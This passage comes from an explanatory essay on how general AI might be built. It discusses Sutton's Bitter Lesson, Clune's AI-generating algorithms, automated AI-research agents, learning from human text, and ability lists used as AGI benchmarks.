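Living things reduce this problem through *weak linkage*, in which parts influence each other through simple signals that depend little on how each part works inside. The same hormone can affect two tissues differently, and one tissue's response can evolve without changing the other's. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), Erden and Faltings recommend such principles to AI designers. They argue that neural networks lack internal organisation, so new learning destroys old knowledge and engineers cannot easily reuse part of a trained network. They designed two learning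 systems to avoid these faults, but nobody has shown that such designs can match a language model.

So far, researchers have not had to combine hundreds of parts by hand, which Clune feared would be necessary. Language models use some of the items on his list, such as attention and skip connections (shortcuts between layers), and do without many others. Much of their internal organisation comes from training.

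### One learner, made larger

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the most effective AI methods are general ones that take advantage of growing computing power. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, helped by learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

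In each case, Sutton says, building in human knowledge helped at first, then progress stalled and a method that could use more computation overtook it. He concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that discover them. He says researchers should not build in space, objects or other agents, which are much the same things Marcus and Davis want to include.

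Sutton's lesson does not depend on when human abilities appeared or whether evolution added them separately. People search only for a good learning method, and training finds the rest. Training also searches through billions of adjustable numbers, but the standard technique, *backpropagation*, computes how to adjust them all at once. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, whereas testing a billion numbers separately would take a billion runs.

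The design of the learner still matters. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep *convolution*, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. Byrnes points out that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, improve at a different rate as they grow than an older type called LSTMs. Enlarging a poor learner can therefore waste a lot of computing power.

Sutton is not sure that large language models are an example of his lesson, though many people cite his essay in favour of making them larger. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build such systems. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their view that the world is far more complex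 than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows.

Sutton has also worked with Carmack at Keen Technologies. In Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*, Sutton says they share a view of what an artificial mind needs. Their partnership shows how the search for a few insights can overlap with the search for a general learner. By 2025 Carmack was experimenting with a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). He thinks researchers have become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the machine acts. His search for missing insights has therefore led him to work on an old ability, since animals have always had to act in real time.

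### Automating the search

Clune proposes an *AI-generating algorithm*, a process that learns to produce general AI with as little human design as possible. One part searches for network architectures, another for learning algorithms, and a third creates environments that teach useful skills. He considers creating the environments the hardest part and the one researchers understand least.

Clune gives two reasons for his proposal. Learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in AI, and he expects the same to happen to the design of AI itself. He also says this is the only approach certain to work, because evolution has already produced the human mind this way. But he acknowledges that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation. Its success on one planet also does not show that it usually succeeds. Clune thinks his approach is more likely than hand design to produce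 general AI first, but he is very unsure.

Early automated searches chose among options that people had listed in advance. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) contrasts them with research agents based on language models, which can propose any idea they can express in words and test by running code. This makes the set of possible designs far larger, but the agents can use what they have learned from text about earlier research to guide their search.

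Two such agents were announced in May 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code used to train the company's Gemini models and cut their training time by about 1 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to create, repeatedly rewrote its own code for solving programming problems but did not change the language model it ran on. Its score on a standard test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It kept many earlier versions as starting points, since a weaker version sometimes led to a stronger one later.

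In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a program that trains a small language model and asked them to improve it in nine ways, such as making the model smaller or training it faster. The new model still had to predict text almost as well as the original. Each search could run up to 100 experiments, each with at most ten minutes of training. The agents cut the model from 50 million parameters to 13 million. In a separate search, they cut the memory needed for training from 44 gigabytes to less than half a gigabyte.

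One of the simplest methods tried one change at a time and kept the ones that helped. It came second overall, ahead of several more elaborate methods, with both language models that Chen and colleagues used as agents. Many useful changes must therefore have been separable enough to find individually.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether improvements add up, by starting a search for one goal from a program that agents had already improved for another.

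| First goal | Second goal | Result of the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | Less computation in training | 34% less computation, with no loss of the first gain |
| Less computation in training | Faster text generation | 87% less time, with no loss of the first gain |
| Fewer parameters | Faster training | 21% less time, but 25% more parameters |

Two of the three pairs of gains were fully compatible, and the third involved a trade-off. In another experiment, an agent drew on ideas from all the searches to produce a model that was the same size as the original but made smaller errors. The agent adapted and simplified the ideas instead of just adding them together.

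Short tests could also mislead. Chen and colleagues took six of the programs that had done best in ten minutes and trained new models with them for an hour. All six led the original for a while, but it had overtaken them all by the end. Testing parts separately saves time only if the test predicts the result the designer cares about.

The agent in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) beat human experts on a similar small benchmark, partly by abandoning weak experiments early. It will provably find the best result eventually, but only among the designs it can reach. *Athanor* (2026), which studies agents that improve models after their first stage of training, argues that the bottleneck is moving from thinking of ideas to running and checking experiments.

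All these searches started with a working program and a score that a computer could calculate. They show that agents can improve existing AI. Finding a wholly different design, such as Byrnes's core of intelligence, would be harder if early versions scored worse than language models, because an agent that keeps only improvements would discard them.

### Learning from human text

Deutsch and Brooks disagreed about whether engineers must first reproduce the abilities people share with other animals. Language models learned from human writing, and came to reason, program and prove theorems without first learning to walk or find food.

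One interpretation is that machines never needed the older base, because a capacity does not need the mechanism that first produced it. Engineers can even add older abilities later, since models that learned to program can now control robots. If this interpretation is right, the fourth premise is true.

The other interpretation is that engineers relied on people for the hard part. The training text was written by people who could see, move, remember and understand one another, and who wrote down much of what they had learned that way. A model with no visual input can still be trained on thousands of descriptions of broken glasses. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is some 80,000 times the capacity of the human genome.

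Byrnes holds this view and says that the power of language models comes almost entirely from imitating human text. He contrasts them with the deaf children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language. He argues that a language model trained from scratch on data without any grammatical language would not invent a grammar as the children did.

Learning from human text also makes later trial and error much shorter. Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation gets a model to the point where some of its answers are right, so that it can then learn by trial and error. Suppose the answer to a problem is 50 characters long. A program that picked characters at random from a set of 30 would need about 10<sup>74</sup> attempts on average, while a model that is right once in a hundred attempts needs about 100. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a language model by trial and error on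 problems with checkable answers. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent.

Human text therefore gives AI a base on which small changes can succeed, as a working ape did for human evolution. Sutton rejects this comparison, arguing that imitation gives a model no goal and so no standard for ranking answers. That is true of predicting text, but DeepSeek's second stage of training supplied such a standard.

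Machines do not always need human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go suits self-play because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games. Machines that do learn from human examples are also not limited to what people already know. Language models have proved theorems that no person had proved, although Byrnes had expected existing human knowledge to be a natural ceiling for them.

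The borrowing interpretation better explains why AI is weak at skills people rarely describe in detail, such as handling cloth. But an engineer who wants a capable machine does not need to care where its abilities came from, as long as the text exists. Machines can do many kinds of reasoning without an animal's mechanisms if they have the written work of people who had them. This does not show that anyone could design such a mind without that writing, so language models are poor evidence that the older base was easy to find.

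Researchers could measure how much a model depends on human descriptions by removing a subject from its training text. They might delete every passage about how liquids pour and spill, then test whether the model can infer this behavior from the remaining text. If it could, with little extra training, it would depend less on human descriptions than Byrnes supposes.

### Lists of abilities as targets

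Some researchers have tried to define the goal by listing what a human mind can do. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They divided these abilities into ten areas, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. In 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a framework that also lists ten abilities, and recommended comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on each one.

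| Hendrycks and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Perception |
| Reading and writing | Generation of outputs such as speech and actions |
| Mathematics | Attention |
| Reasoning about new problems | Learning |
| Working memory | Memory |
| Storing long-term memories | Reasoning |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Awareness of one's own thinking |
| Visual processing | Executive functions, such as planning and self-control |
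| Auditory processing | Problem solving |
| Speed | Social cognition |

Such lists are useful for finding gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at 27 per cent and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, at 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. A total score can hide such a gap, since a machine could get 90 per cent and still be unable to remember anything new from one day to the next.

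A list of ten abilities does not mean a designer needs ten components. Both lists describe the human mind, but one splits memory into three parts and the other treats it as one. Problem solving probably depends on most of the other abilities in Google DeepMind's list, and one learning method produced GPT-5's skills in both mathematics and writing.

The method behind the list from Hendrycks and colleagues also misses some abilities. It draws on a theory of intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. An ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree, such as learning a first language, hardly shows up in such data, however much brain design it requires. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. Those abilities are among the oldest and are still the hardest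 to reproduce in robots.

A machine can also pass a test in a different way from a person. Hendrycks and colleagues note that language models compensate for their lack of long-term memory by processing a very large amount of text at once. That may be enough for a day's work, but it takes much more computation as the text grows, and it would not work for years of experience.

To learn about design from such a list, researchers would have to measure how changing one ability affects the others. They could train a model on each of the ten abilities in turn and record its scores on the other nine, which gives 90 effects. If most were close to zero, engineers could improve the abilities one at a time. With large losses, they would have to find changes that worked together.
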